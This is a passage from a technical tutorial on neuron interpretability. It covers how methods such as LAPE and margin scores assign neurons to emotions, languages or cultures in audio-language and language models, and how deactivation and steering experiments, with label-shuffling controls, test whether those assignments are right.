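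Centring can also remove a real difference. The average for joy would rise by the same 0.03 if a tenth of the neurons fired 0.30 more often on joy and the rest didn't change. Subtracting 0.03 from every neuron would then make the unaffected 90% look less selective for joy than they are. The median helps to tell these cases apart. For each neuron, the researcher subtracts its average firing probability over the other emotions from its firing probability for joy, then takes the median of these differences. A shift of 0.03 in every neuron moves the median by 0.03, while a large change in a tenth of them hardly moves it. It would be sensible to centre by the median and to treat neurons that change label as uncertain.

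### A stable label can still be the wrong one

A neuron may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept in the data. Suppose two speakers recorded all the clips, and a neuron fires on 50% of the first speaker's tokens and 10% of the second speaker's, whatever the emotion. If the first speaker supplied 80% of the anger tokens and 20% of the joy tokens, the neuron's firing probability is 0.42 for anger and 0.18 for joy, so it looks like a good anger neuron. Collecting more clips in the same proportions only makes this false label seem more certain, and resampling the clips will reproduce the label almost every time.

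The researcher can detect the error by computing a separate profile for each speaker, because each profile is then flat across emotions. Weighting the two speakers equally gives 0.30 for each emotion. The same method works for topics, microphones or collections of recordings, as long as every combination occurs in the data. If one speaker recorded all the angry clips and the other all the joyful ones, no reweighting can separate speaker from emotion, and the researcher needs new data.

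Selecting only the clips that a model labels correctly can introduce a difference of this kind. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons* reports that MiniCPM-o-4.5 correctly labels 99% of neutral clips but only 20% of angry ones, averaged over 12 languages. The neutral profile therefore comes from almost all the neutral clips, while the anger profile comes from a fifth of the angry ones. If those are mostly the loudest angry clips, a neuron that responds to loud voices could get an anger label. Recording activations on the other angry clips would show whether the label depends on this selection.

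Neurons that appear selective for a language may instead be selective for a topic, because the Wikipedia articles in two languages may cover different subjects. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* avoids this problem by using translations of the same sentences. It then changes one property of the text at a time and looks for the language neurons again.

Converting the text to Latin letters replaced most of the neurons that LAPE selected. For Hindi, even dropping the accents and other marks from the converted text produced a largely different set. The neurons also changed in larger models that could translate the converted text fairly well, so an inability to read it may not fully explain the change.

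Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect on which neurons were selected. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the Jaccard similarity between the selections before and after shuffling was often above 0.7. So a neuron that LAPE labels "Hindi" may respond to the script or to particular words, and depend little on word order. That doesn't matter for some purposes, but someone studying grammar should check whether the neuron is still selected when the script changes, or use a narrower label such as "Hindi in its usual script".

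### Labels from other datasets and languages

Testing an assignment on a second dataset can reveal errors that resampling the first one can't. The emotion lists need to match because they affect both the entropy and the possible labels. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman used three datasets that all include anger, joy, neutral speech and sadness, but only one has frustration and only two have surprise. A fair comparison would recompute every profile on the four shared emotions. They also deactivated masks from one dataset while testing on another. The emotion-specific effects often carried over, but unevenly, and neutral masks were the least reliable.

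*Multilingual Emotion Neurons* examines stability across languages in much more detail, using four audio-language models and 12 languages, with one collection of recordings per language. The researchers used eight languages to find the neurons (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu) and four only for testing (French, German, Persian and Russian). The emotion labels were anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. For each language and emotion, they took up to 50 clips that the model had labelled correctly, ranked the neurons by the margin score and kept the top 0.5%.

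The masks from different languages overlapped little, with a Jaccard similarity mostly below 0.10 and never above 0.16. This is still far more than chance, because two random masks that each select 0.5% of neurons would have a similarity of about 0.0025. At a similarity of 0.10, each mask shares about 18% of its neurons with the other. The full rankings were also positively correlated, with coefficients mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in two of the models and up to about 0.6 in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

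A natural check is to compare two masks built from different clips in the *same* language. If their similarity is also well below 1, sampling noise explains part of the disagreement between languages. This seems likely with 50 clips. If each clip had 100 tokens and the correlation within a clip were 0.1, as in the earlier example, D would get the wrong label in about 27% of samples. The researchers found that using more than about 50 clips barely changed the effects of the masks, but individual neurons can still enter or leave the mask after its overall effect has stabilized.

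#### Three ways to combine languages

To find neurons that work across languages, the researchers combined the evidence from the eight languages in three ways:

- *Overlap Fusion* rescales the scores within each language and gives a neuron its lowest score in any language. It also requires the neuron to prefer the same emotion in all of them.
- *Joint Fusion* adds up the firing counts and token counts from all languages, then computes the margin score from the totals. Languages with more tokens therefore have more influence.
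- *Consistency-Regularized Fusion* (CR-Fusion) rescales the scores within each language, averages them, and subtracts a penalty for variation between languages:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ matters a great deal. Here are three invented neurons with rescaled scores for one emotion in three languages:

| Neuron | Scores | Lowest score | Mean | CR-Fusion, λ = 0.3 | CR-Fusion, λ = 3 |
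|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H | 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.9 |
| I | 9, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.7 | −9.7 |

H has a higher score than G in every language, yet a penalty of 3 ranks G first. A strong penalty thus favours consistently weak neurons. It also lowers the rank of neurons whose scores vary only because some languages have little data. In the study, the masks worked best with small penalties and were about as ineffective as random masks by $\lambda = 3$. The study's final value was 0.3.

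The next table gives the self–cross gap under deactivation, in percentage points, averaged across all 12 languages. More negative values mean a more emotion-specific effect. The second column gives the best of the eight single-language masks.

| Model | Best single language | Overlap | Joint | CR-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.83 (English) | −9.72 | −9.33 | −9.92 |
| Kimi-Audio | −13.66 (Urdu) | −7.18 | −16.98 | −17.60 |
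| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −7.64 (Mandarin) | −4.71 | −6.26 | −8.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.99 (English) | +0.58 | −6.05 | −7.07 |

CR-Fusion has the most negative gap in every model, although its lead over the best single language is tiny in the last two models. Even a tie would be useful, because a researcher doesn't know in advance which language will work best. Under steering, CR-Fusion beat the best single-language mask in three models and did slightly worse in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Leaving out any one of the eight languages changed the deactivation results somewhat, so no single language was responsible for the improvement.

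#### How much of the preference is shared

The study also estimates how much of a neuron's emotional preference is the same in every language. For neuron $n$, language $\ell$ and emotion $c$, it splits the firing probability into

$$P_n^{(\ell,c)} = m_n + u_n^{(\ell)} + b_n^{(c)} + \gamma_n^{(\ell,c)} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $m_n$ is the neuron's overall activity, and $u_n^{(\ell)}$ is how much more or less it fires in language $\ell$, regardless of emotion. The emotional preference shared by all languages is $b_n^{(c)}$, and the part specific to one language is $\gamma_n^{(\ell,c)}$. The *invariant share* is the variance of $b$ divided by the combined variance of $b$ and $\gamma$. It is 1 if the neuron's preferences are identical in every language and 0 if the languages have no shared preference.

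Among the top-ranked neurons, the invariant share was 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio and 0.59 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. A label assigned using one language therefore depends a good deal on features specific to that language or its recordings.

These figures are less certain than they look. The study corrects for noise with the formula $P(1-P)/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, and finds that noise accounts for 13–22% of the apparent language-specific variation. The formula assumes that tokens are independent. If correlation within clips tripled the noise variance, the range would be 39–66%, and the true invariant shares would be higher. The reported shares could also be too high, because they cover the neurons with the largest margins after pooling all the languages, which favours neurons that behave alike across languages. The highest share for any single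 emotion, 0.72 for fear in MiniCPM-o-4.5, is based on only 36 correctly labelled clips, with none in Arabic or Polish.

Missing data can change the labels. If a neuron fires often on all Arabic speech but there are no Arabic fear clips, pooling the counts across languages lowers its firing probability for fear relative to the other emotions. The researchers compared the masks from Joint Fusion with masks based on $m_n + b_n^{(c)}$, which accounts for differences between languages. The masks were almost identical in the two models with complete data, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.98, but the similarity was 0.41 and 0.63 in the two with missing data.

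It's also unclear whether the language-specific part comes from language. Some collections contain acted emotions and others natural speech, and the researchers found that this difference explained similarities between languages at least as well as linguistic relatedness did. To separate the effect of language from that of recording type, they would need several kinds of recordings in the same language.

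### What to report

Small choices in method can substantially change which neurons are assigned to a concept. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, calls the method "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". To even out the group sizes, the study takes the average number of neurons per language and selects that many for each. Readers need the original group sizes to judge a step like this.

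A study that uses an assignment rule should therefore report:

- The full rule, including whether a neuron can join several masks, what happens to ties, and whether the probabilities were centred.
- Every threshold and the order in which the steps apply them. *Language Arithmetics*, for example, varies the percentage of neurons that pass the entropy filter from 1% to 5%.
- The number of utterances and tokens for each concept, and the size of each group before and after any trimming or filling. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) gives the proportion of neurons for every language and model. English again has the fewest, while Quechua, Swahili and Tamil have very high proportions in some models.
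- The overlap between every pair of masks, together with the overlap expected by chance. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports Jaccard *distance*, which is one minus the similarity, so it's important to state which measure the numbers refer to.
- How often each neuron keeps its label when the utterances are resampled, summarised for each mask. For example, a study could report that 80% of the neurons in the anger mask had the same label in at least 95 of 100 resamples, along with the average Jaccard similarity between the resampled masks.

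## What deactivation and steering reveal about an assignment

A researcher who has a mask for each of five emotions can deactivate the neurons in one mask at a time and measure accuracy on clips of every emotion. The 25 accuracy changes form a matrix with a row for each mask and a column for each evaluated emotion. The diagonal entries are self-effects, and the others are cross-effects.

### Reading the matrix

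If each mask affects only its own concept, the matrix has large values on the diagonal and near-zero values elsewhere. The invented examples below show how this pattern changes when the masks are faulty. Each cell lists the accuracy changes on anger, joy and sadness clips, in that order.

| Situation | Anger mask | Joy mask | Sadness mask | Self–cross gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron has the right label | −12, 0, 0 | 0, −12, 0 | 0, 0, −12 | −12 |
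| Half of the neurons have the wrong label | −6, −3, −3 | −3, −6, −3 | −3, −3, −6 | −3 |
| All three masks are the same | −7, −2, −3 | −7, −2, −3 | −7, −2, −3 | 0 |
| The neurons are inert | 0, +1, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | +1, −1, 0 | 0 |

Mislabelled neurons weaken the diagonal and move the damage to other concepts. Suppose that each neuron matters for exactly one of $k$ concepts, that the neurons' effects add up, and that a share $s$ of each mask has the right label, with the errors spread evenly over the other concepts. The gap then shrinks to

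$$\frac{ks-1}{k-1}$$

of its value with perfect labels. With five emotions, 60% correct labels would halve the gap, and 20%, which is what random labelling would achieve, would remove it.

Masks that share most of their neurons produce similar rows. The columns can still differ, because some emotions are easier to disrupt than others. Inert neurons, which have little effect on the task, leave the whole matrix close to zero. Identical masks and inert neurons both give a gap of zero, so the researcher needs the full matrix to tell them apart.

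### Language masks from entropy and a threshold

The first intervention results for LAPE were encouraging. Tang and colleagues used the threshold rule to build a mask for each language, deactivated the masks in LLaMA-2 7B, and measured perplexity on a million tokens of recent Wikipedia text per language. The large increases were mostly in the language whose mask was deactivated. This pattern was not clear when neurons were selected by LAP or by how much training in one language changed the model's parameters. LAPE produced similar results in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

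For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they also asked the model open-ended questions in six languages and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. The unmodified model scored between 2.86 and 4.30. Subtracting its scores from those after deactivation gives this matrix:

| Deactivated mask | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
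| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |
| Random neurons | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |

In every column, the language's own mask does the most damage, but some masks harm another language more than their own. The Spanish mask lowers French by 1.62 points and Spanish by 1.50, the Japanese mask harms Chinese slightly more than Japanese, and the Vietnamese mask harms both French and Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese.

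Rows and columns can lead to different conclusions because a column compares several masks on one language, while a row compares one mask on several languages. In a column, a larger mask may do more damage just because of its size, though this matters little here because all six masks have between about 5,000 and 6,200 neurons. In a row, some languages may be easier to disrupt than others. French and Spanish, for example, lose a lot under most of the masks.

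Adding two languages' self-effects and subtracting the two cross-effects between them cancels out both kinds of difference. The result is −2.29 for Chinese and French, −1.22 for Chinese and Japanese, but only −0.35 for French and Spanish. Swapping the labels on the French and Spanish masks would therefore hardly change the damage to those two languages. The two masks may share many neurons, or each may contain different neurons that serve both languages. It's hard to tell which explanation is right because Tang and colleagues report an overlap figure for Chinese and Japanese but not for French and Spanish.

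Averaged over the matrix, the self-effect is −1.39 and the cross-effect is −0.63, while random neurons have almost no effect. So the labels are informative, but the masks also contain neurons that the model uses for other languages.

The same masks worked well for steering. When Tang and colleagues raised each neuron's activation to its average for the desired language, the share of answers in that language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The quality score rose in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

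*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested masks from LAPE with a threshold on 18 languages and six models. The strongest intervention set each neuron to the highest average value it had reached on any sentence in the mask's language. On XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning, this changed accuracy by between −0.76 and +1.27 points when the mask matched the language of the question, and by between −3.38 and −7.19 points when it didn't. Matching masks therefore did much better than mismatched ones, but mainly because the mismatched masks reduced accuracy. This is still evidence for the labels, because the effect depends heavily on which language's mask the researcher uses.

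### Emotion masks in speech recognition

LAPE did much worse on emotions. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman tested three audio-language models on emotional speech from IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast. For each clip, the models chose one of five emotions, listed in random order so that a tendency to answer "1" couldn't favour any emotion. The test sets had 200 clips per emotion for IEMOCAP and MELD, and 500 for MSP-Podcast.

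Each mask contained 0.5% of the neurons. The table gives the self-effect, cross-effect and gap under deactivation, in percentage points, averaged over the three collections.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | −7.62, −7.33, gap −0.29 | +0.27, −0.55, gap +0.83 | −34.62, −35.30, gap +0.68 |
| LAPE | +1.04, +0.04, gap +1.00 | −0.81, −0.92, gap +0.10 | −6.49, −1.88, gap −4.61 |
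| MAD | −13.09, +0.19, gap −13.28 | −13.63, −1.27, gap −12.36 | −15.17, −1.96, gap −13.21 |
| Margin score | −13.50, +1.75, gap −15.25 | −11.65, +0.44, gap −12.09 | −14.63, +0.70, gap −15.33 |

LAP shows why a large self-effect is not enough. In Audio Flamingo 3, its masks lower accuracy by 34.6 points on their own emotion and 35.3 points on the others. The unmodified model averages about 54%, so the masks leave it close to the 20% it would get by guessing. On MELD, accuracy falls to about 13%, which suggests that the model often no longer gives a valid answer. Damage this broad is expected if neurons like E, which fire on nearly everything, fill all five masks. In Kimi-Audio, however, the LAP masks have almost no effect, so neurons that fire very often aren't always important for the task.

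LAPE's gaps in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Kimi-Audio are hard to distinguish from zero. If deactivating a mask's neurons switches the model's answer between right and wrong on 10% of clips, the standard error of a self-effect measured on 1,000 clips is about one point, or about half a point after averaging over the three collections. The gap in Audio Flamingo 3 is much clearer because it is negative in all three collections and almost a third as large as the margin score's gap, so LAPE found some emotion-specific neurons there.

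The paper's appendix, which breaks the results down by collection, contains some errors. For Audio Flamingo 3 on IEMOCAP, it lists the same cross-effects for LAPE, MAD and the margin score as it does for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MSP-Podcast, and these don't match the listed gaps. The gaps do agree with the averages in the main table, so this looks like a copying mistake that didn't affect the main results.

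A second duplication affects the steering results. On MSP-Podcast, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Audio Flamingo 3 have the same LAP figures and the same LAPE figures, and these do affect the main table. LAPE's average steering gap for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is +0.40, but it would be −0.26 without MSP-Podcast. The duplication doesn't affect the margin score, whose steering gaps are +3.33 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, +2.78 for Kimi-Audio and +4.07 for Audio Flamingo 3.

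#### Lost accuracy can reappear in other emotions

The margin score's self-effects are large, but its masks do little damage to overall accuracy. On MELD, deactivating them in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B costs the mask's own emotion 19.6 points on average and raises each of the other four by 3.4. Every emotion has the same number of test clips, so overall accuracy falls by only

$$\frac{19.6 - 4 \times 3.4}{5} = 1.2 \text{ points.}$$

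Part of the self-effect may therefore come from the model giving that answer less often, as can happen in any multiple-choice test. Such an effect is still emotion-specific and supports the labels, but it is weaker evidence that the neurons are necessary for distinguishing the sound of anger from that of sadness. Reporting how often the model gives each answer, with and without the mask, would help separate a shift in answer frequency from a loss of the ability to distinguish the emotions.

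### Culture masks in models that answer questions about images

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues split about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from 25 cultural groups in half, using one half to find neurons and the other to test them. All of the questions were in English, so that a "Japanese" mask wouldn't just contain neurons for the Japanese language. The LAPE masks came from the pool-and-rank method.

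Besides accuracy, they measured the *flip rate*, the percentage of questions on which the model's answer changed. This helps identify inert neurons, because a mask can change many answers without changing accuracy much. The gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | LAPE self-effect | LAPE cross-effect | LAPE gap | Margin score gap | Flip rate: LAPE masks on their own culture | Flip rate: random mask |
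|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.05 | −4.88 | 4.64% | 4.66% |
| Pangea-7B | −0.74 | −0.37 | −0.38 | −3.61 | 6.52% | 6.45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −4.43 | −4.44 | +0.01 | −0.76 | 11.44% | 7.01% |

LAPE's gap is close to zero in all three models, but probably for different reasons. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, masking the neurons LAPE selects changes no more answers than masking random neurons, so the selected neurons seem to have almost no effect on this task. In LLaVA, LAPE's masks do more damage than any other method's, but the damage is the same whichever culture's mask the researchers use, which suggests that the masks for different cultures largely overlap.

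There are 25 cultures and the pool is only five times the size of one mask, so the average neuron in the pool belongs to at least five masks. If each mask were a random fifth of the pool, any two would share about a fifth of their neurons. The real overlap is probably much higher, because pool-and-rank favours the neurons that fire most often, and firing probabilities differ little between cultures (the average neuron's standard deviation across cultures was only 1.5 to 2 percentage points). The paper doesn't report the overlap between its LAPE masks.

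A diagonal can also disappear when the concepts are very similar. In a separate experiment with the margin score, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues treated six language groups in India as separate cultures. The self-effects ranged from −3.0 to +4.0 points, and deactivating the Marathi mask improved accuracy on Marathi questions by 4 points. That is about four questions out of 101, so it could easily be chance. Still, the six groups showed no strong diagonal like the one for the 25 broader groups.

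### Emotion masks in generated speech

In the recognition study, the models only had to name an emotion. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues asked three models to turn neutral English speech into happy, angry, sad or surprised speech while keeping the words. They then doubled the gate values of the neurons in one mask. In this study's matrix, each row is the mask they amplified and each column is the emotion they requested. The masks again contained 0.5% of the neurons, selected using up to 50 successful conversions per emotion. The LAPE masks came from pool and rank.

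Two automatic judges evaluated whether each result had the requested emotion. The first, emotion2vec+large, relies mostly on the sound of the voice. The second, Qwen3-Omni-30B, is a large audio-language model whose judgments may also depend on the speaker's words. The table gives the gap for each judge in percentage points. Positive values are better.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Kimi-Audio |
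|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | −0.25, −0.03 | +0.09, −0.23 | +1.17, +1.22 |
| LAPE | −0.39, −0.77 | −0.10, −0.01 | +0.16, −0.94 |
| Margin score | +3.93, +3.65 | −0.12, +0.31 | +1.38, +6.70 |

The margin score has the best gap in most cases, but the results are more mixed than for recognition. The two judges disagree strongly about Kimi-Audio. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, no method has much effect. The unmodified model produced the requested emotion in only 2% of attempts according to the first judge and 8% according to the second, so doubling the neurons' existing activity may not be enough to help. When a model can barely do the task, a flat matrix is weak evidence about its masks.

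LAPE's neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B affect the model's output, but their labels don't predict which emotion they promote. According to the first judge, amplifying a LAPE mask increased the success rate for the requested emotion by 1.82 points when the mask matched that emotion and by 2.21 points when it didn't. The neurons may therefore make the model's speech more emotional in general. Amplifying a LAPE mask also raised the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing or added words relative to the length of the original) from 19% to about 35%, compared with 23% when random neurons were amplified.

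Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues found a real example of inert neurons when they repeated the procedure in the part of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B that turns the language model's output into sound. Every method's gap was close to zero or negative, and the word error rate hardly changed. Even the margin score failed, although it had worked well in the same model's language component.

Word errors also show why a large gap can be misleading. Multiplying the margin score's neurons by three instead of two made the model produce the requested emotion more often, increasing the gap to +9.02 and +20.64. But the model no longer said the right sentence, and its word error rate reached 204%. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

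Twenty listeners also compared speech from the unmodified model with speech generated while amplifying the margin score's mask for the requested emotion. They preferred the modified version in 62% of comparisons and the original in 27%. This shows that people can hear the effect, but it doesn't test the labels, because the listeners never heard speech generated with another emotion's mask.

### What a random mask can rule out

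In the recognition study, deactivating a random 0.5% of neurons changed accuracy by about half a point or less, averaged over five random masks, so the loss of a few thousand arbitrary neurons can't explain self-effects of 12 to 15 points. The culture study used a single random mask for all 25 cultures, so its random baseline is more likely to be unrepresentative.

Random neurons differ from selected ones in more than selectivity. They usually fire less often than the neurons LAP selects, and they are spread evenly over the layers, while selective neurons tend to be concentrated in a few. In a pilot test, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman tried random masks with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real masks and found similar effects. They don't report results for masks that also match firing rates.

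The best evidence in these studies of whether the labels are right is the cross-effect, which comes from masks chosen by the same method for other concepts. A random mask can't provide this evidence because it has no label.

### Why these comparisons don't show what went wrong

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman conclude that scores based purely on firing probability or entropy are often insufficient for isolating emotion-specific neurons. Their results show that, in these models, the margin score builds much better emotion masks than their LAPE procedure, but they don't show that LAPE does worse because it uses entropy.

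The margin-score and LAPE procedures differ in how they score neurons and assign them to masks. The margin score puts each neuron in only one mask. For LAPE, the recognition study doesn't specify an assignment rule, and the culture and speech-generation studies allow a neuron to be in several masks. Those two studies also require LAPE's neurons to exceed a high activity threshold, which can exclude very selective neurons. The margin score has no such threshold.

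A large gap requires both effective neurons and reasonably good labels, so the margin score must provide both. When a method fails, either could be missing.

The published numbers offer some clues. With equal numbers of clips per emotion, the average of the whole matrix is the change in overall accuracy for a typical mask:

| Model | LAPE | Margin score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
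| Kimi-Audio | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, the LAPE masks do slightly more total damage than the margin masks, but less of it affects the intended emotion, which suggests a problem with the assignment. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Kimi-Audio, the LAPE masks do little more harm than random ones, which suggests a problem with the score. But gains on some emotions can cancel losses on others, as they did on MELD, so a small average change doesn't prove that the neurons have no effect. Flip rates would be more informative, but the recognition study doesn't report them.

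Mislabelling alone also seems unlikely to explain LAPE's near-zero gaps. By the earlier formula, it would do so only if about 20% of the labels were right, which is no better than chance. The margin score gives each neuron the same label as argmax, and those labels clearly work, at least for neurons with large margins. If the recognition study also used argmax for LAPE, its labels should have been better than chance too, unless most of the low-entropy neurons had two or more nearly equal peaks, as D does. If it used pool and rank instead, nearly identical masks could explain the gaps.

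Tang and colleagues' success with languages doesn't resolve this either, because they used a different assignment rule and far more data, and languages may be easier to separate than emotions. Their result shows that an entropy filter can lead to useful masks, so the score isn't always the problem.

### A test that separates the score from the labels

To find out which part failed, a researcher can keep the selected neurons fixed and change only their labels. Neither Tang and colleagues nor the three studies of emotions and cultures report such a test, but it would need only tools that they already used. For LAPE and five emotions, it could work like this:

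1. **Fix the set of neurons.** Select neurons by entropy, with any activity threshold, and save the list.
2. **Deactivate the whole set at once.** Compare the result with random sets of the same size that match its layers and firing rates. No labels are involved, so this tests only the selection.
3. **Label the neurons by argmax.** Trim the masks to equal size, deactivate them one at a time and record the full matrix, including flip rates.
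4. **Shuffle the labels.** Let neurons exchange labels only with others in the same layer that fire about equally often. Every shuffled mask then has the same size as the real one, with nearly the same layers and firing rates.
5. **Repeat the shuffle 19 times.** If the labels carried no information, the real gap would be the most negative of the 20 only 5% of the time.

With 1,000 test clips, the 20 labellings of five masks require 100,000 short answers from the model, 20 times as many as for a single matrix.

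In an experiment similar to the second step, the recognition study by Zhao, Schuller and Sisman tested whether amplifying the neurons of all five emotions together would improve recognition without anyone choosing an emotion. At the highest gain they tried, average accuracy rose by about 1 point in Audio Flamingo 3 and fell by about 3 points in Kimi-Audio. So the combined effect can be very different from the effects of separate masks, possibly because the emotions compete for the same answer.

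For that reason, the researcher needs both the test of the whole set and the test of the labels:

| Deactivating the whole set | Real labels compared with shuffled ones | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than matched random neurons | Clearly more negative gap | The score and the labels both work |
| More harm than matched random neurons | Similar gap | The neurons matter, but the labels don't match their effects |
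| No more harm than matched random neurons | Similar gap | The score mostly selected inert neurons |
| No more harm than matched random neurons | Clearly more negative gap | The masks work separately, but their effects cancel when combined |

In the first two cases, it would also be worth checking that the harm is specific to emotion recognition, for example by asking the model to transcribe the same clips with the neurons switched off.

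A researcher can compare assignment rules on the same set of neurons, say A, B, C and D. A threshold of 0.40 gives C no label, so comparing the threshold rule with argmax on all four would partly test the effect of dropping C. Comparing them on only A, B and D avoids this. Both rules label A and B alike, so any difference comes from D, which the threshold rule also puts in the joy mask. In a real model, neurons like D would make the threshold masks larger, and the researcher would need to trim them at random to the size of the argmax masks.

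Shuffling also works for rules that let a neuron join several masks. Neurons then exchange their complete sets of labels, so one labelled "anger and joy" might trade with one labelled "sadness". This preserves the size of each mask and the overlap between masks, which matters for pool and rank. If pool and rank produces almost identical masks, the real and shuffled gaps will both be close to zero, and the researcher will have to reduce the overlap before testing anything else.

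To compare scores, the researcher instead keeps the labelling rule fixed and varies the score. One set of masks would contain the neurons with the lowest entropy, and the other those with the largest margins. Both sets would be labelled by argmax and matched in size, layers and firing rates. If the margin masks still have a much larger gap, entropy is the worse score for this purpose. If the difference disappears, LAPE's poor results on emotions probably came from how the studies assigned or filtered its neurons.

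If a set of neurons clearly matters for emotion recognition but its argmax labels do no better than shuffled ones, then firing probability is the wrong evidence for labelling those neurons. The researcher could try labelling them by the effects of switching them off instead.

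## When the concept a neuron prefers is not the one it affects

A neuron's label can be wrong for an intervention even when the firing probabilities behind it are exact. They describe the inputs on which the neuron's gate opens, whereas deactivating the neuron removes its output. The effect of removing it depends on how that output influences the model's answer.

Suppose neuron J has the same firing profile as neuron A, 0.60 on anger and 0.10 on every other emotion. Any rule based on firing probabilities treats the two alike. But each neuron adds $g_n v_n w_n$ to its block's output, where $w_n$ is the $n$-th column of $W_o$, and the two columns can point in quite different directions. Suppose later layers turn A's output into a higher score for anger and J's into a higher score for sadness.

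If J adds 2 to the sadness score on every token where it fires, and the model averages the scores over a clip, then J adds 1.2 to the average on anger clips and 0.2 on all others. The table shows the effect of deactivating J, assuming the model converts its scores into probabilities with a softmax. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct emotion, so a negative change is an improvement.

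| Clips | Probability of "sadness" before | Change in sadness score | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.20 | −1.2 | −0.15 |
| Sadness | 0.60 | −0.2 | +0.08 |

Deactivating J makes the model better at recognising anger and slightly worse at recognising sadness. Amplifying J would make the model more likely to label angry clips as sad. So argmax correctly identifies J's preferred emotion, but J weakens any anger mask that contains it. A network could plausibly learn a neuron like this to offset others that raise the anger score too much.

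Real neurons can be harder to describe than J. Because $v_n$ can have either sign, one neuron may raise the sadness score on some tokens and lower it on others. Later layers may also not use its output, or may compensate when that output is removed.

### Code neurons and maths problems

There is some evidence of a similar mismatch in language models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, looked for neurons that prefer English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code. For each neuron, they averaged $|g_n v_n|$ over each kind of text, then divided each average by the sum of all four to get the neuron's share for that category. The mask for each category contained the 2% of neurons with the largest shares.

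They then tested the masks on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written in English:

| Deactivated mask | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |

The code mask does the most damage in every model, although the problems contain no code. Accuracy is between 16 and 24 percentage points lower with the code mask than with the random mask. For Qwen the gap is 17 points, but this makes the damage look larger because the random mask happened to raise accuracy there. Compared with the unmodified model, the loss is 12 points, although Armstrong and colleagues call the 17-point figure conservative. The accuracies are consistent with a test of 150 questions, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points, so the exact size of each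 drop is uncertain even though the overall pattern is clear.

The "code" neurons may prefer code but affect maths, or they may fire just as often on maths problems, in which case their label is too narrow. Maths wasn't among the four categories, so recording the neurons' activations on GSM8K would help to tell the two explanations apart. In either case, deactivating them to remove the model's programming ability would also make it worse at maths.

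### Assigning neurons by their effect

The obvious alternative is to label a neuron by what happens without it. For each concept, the researcher measures

$$E_n^{(c)} = L_c(\text{neuron } n \text{ set to zero}) - L_c,$$

where $L_c$ is the model's average loss on inputs labelled $c$, and assigns the neuron to the concept with the largest positive value. For J this is sadness.

With 352,000 neurons and 1,000 clips, this takes 352 million runs. It is feasible for small networks. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, deactivated every channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time. For larger models, researchers usually estimate the effect from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's value changes:

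$$E_n^{(c)} \approx -\,g_n \frac{\partial L_c}{\partial g_n}.$$

The right-hand side is an average over the inputs. Estimating it for every neuron takes one forward and one backward pass per clip.

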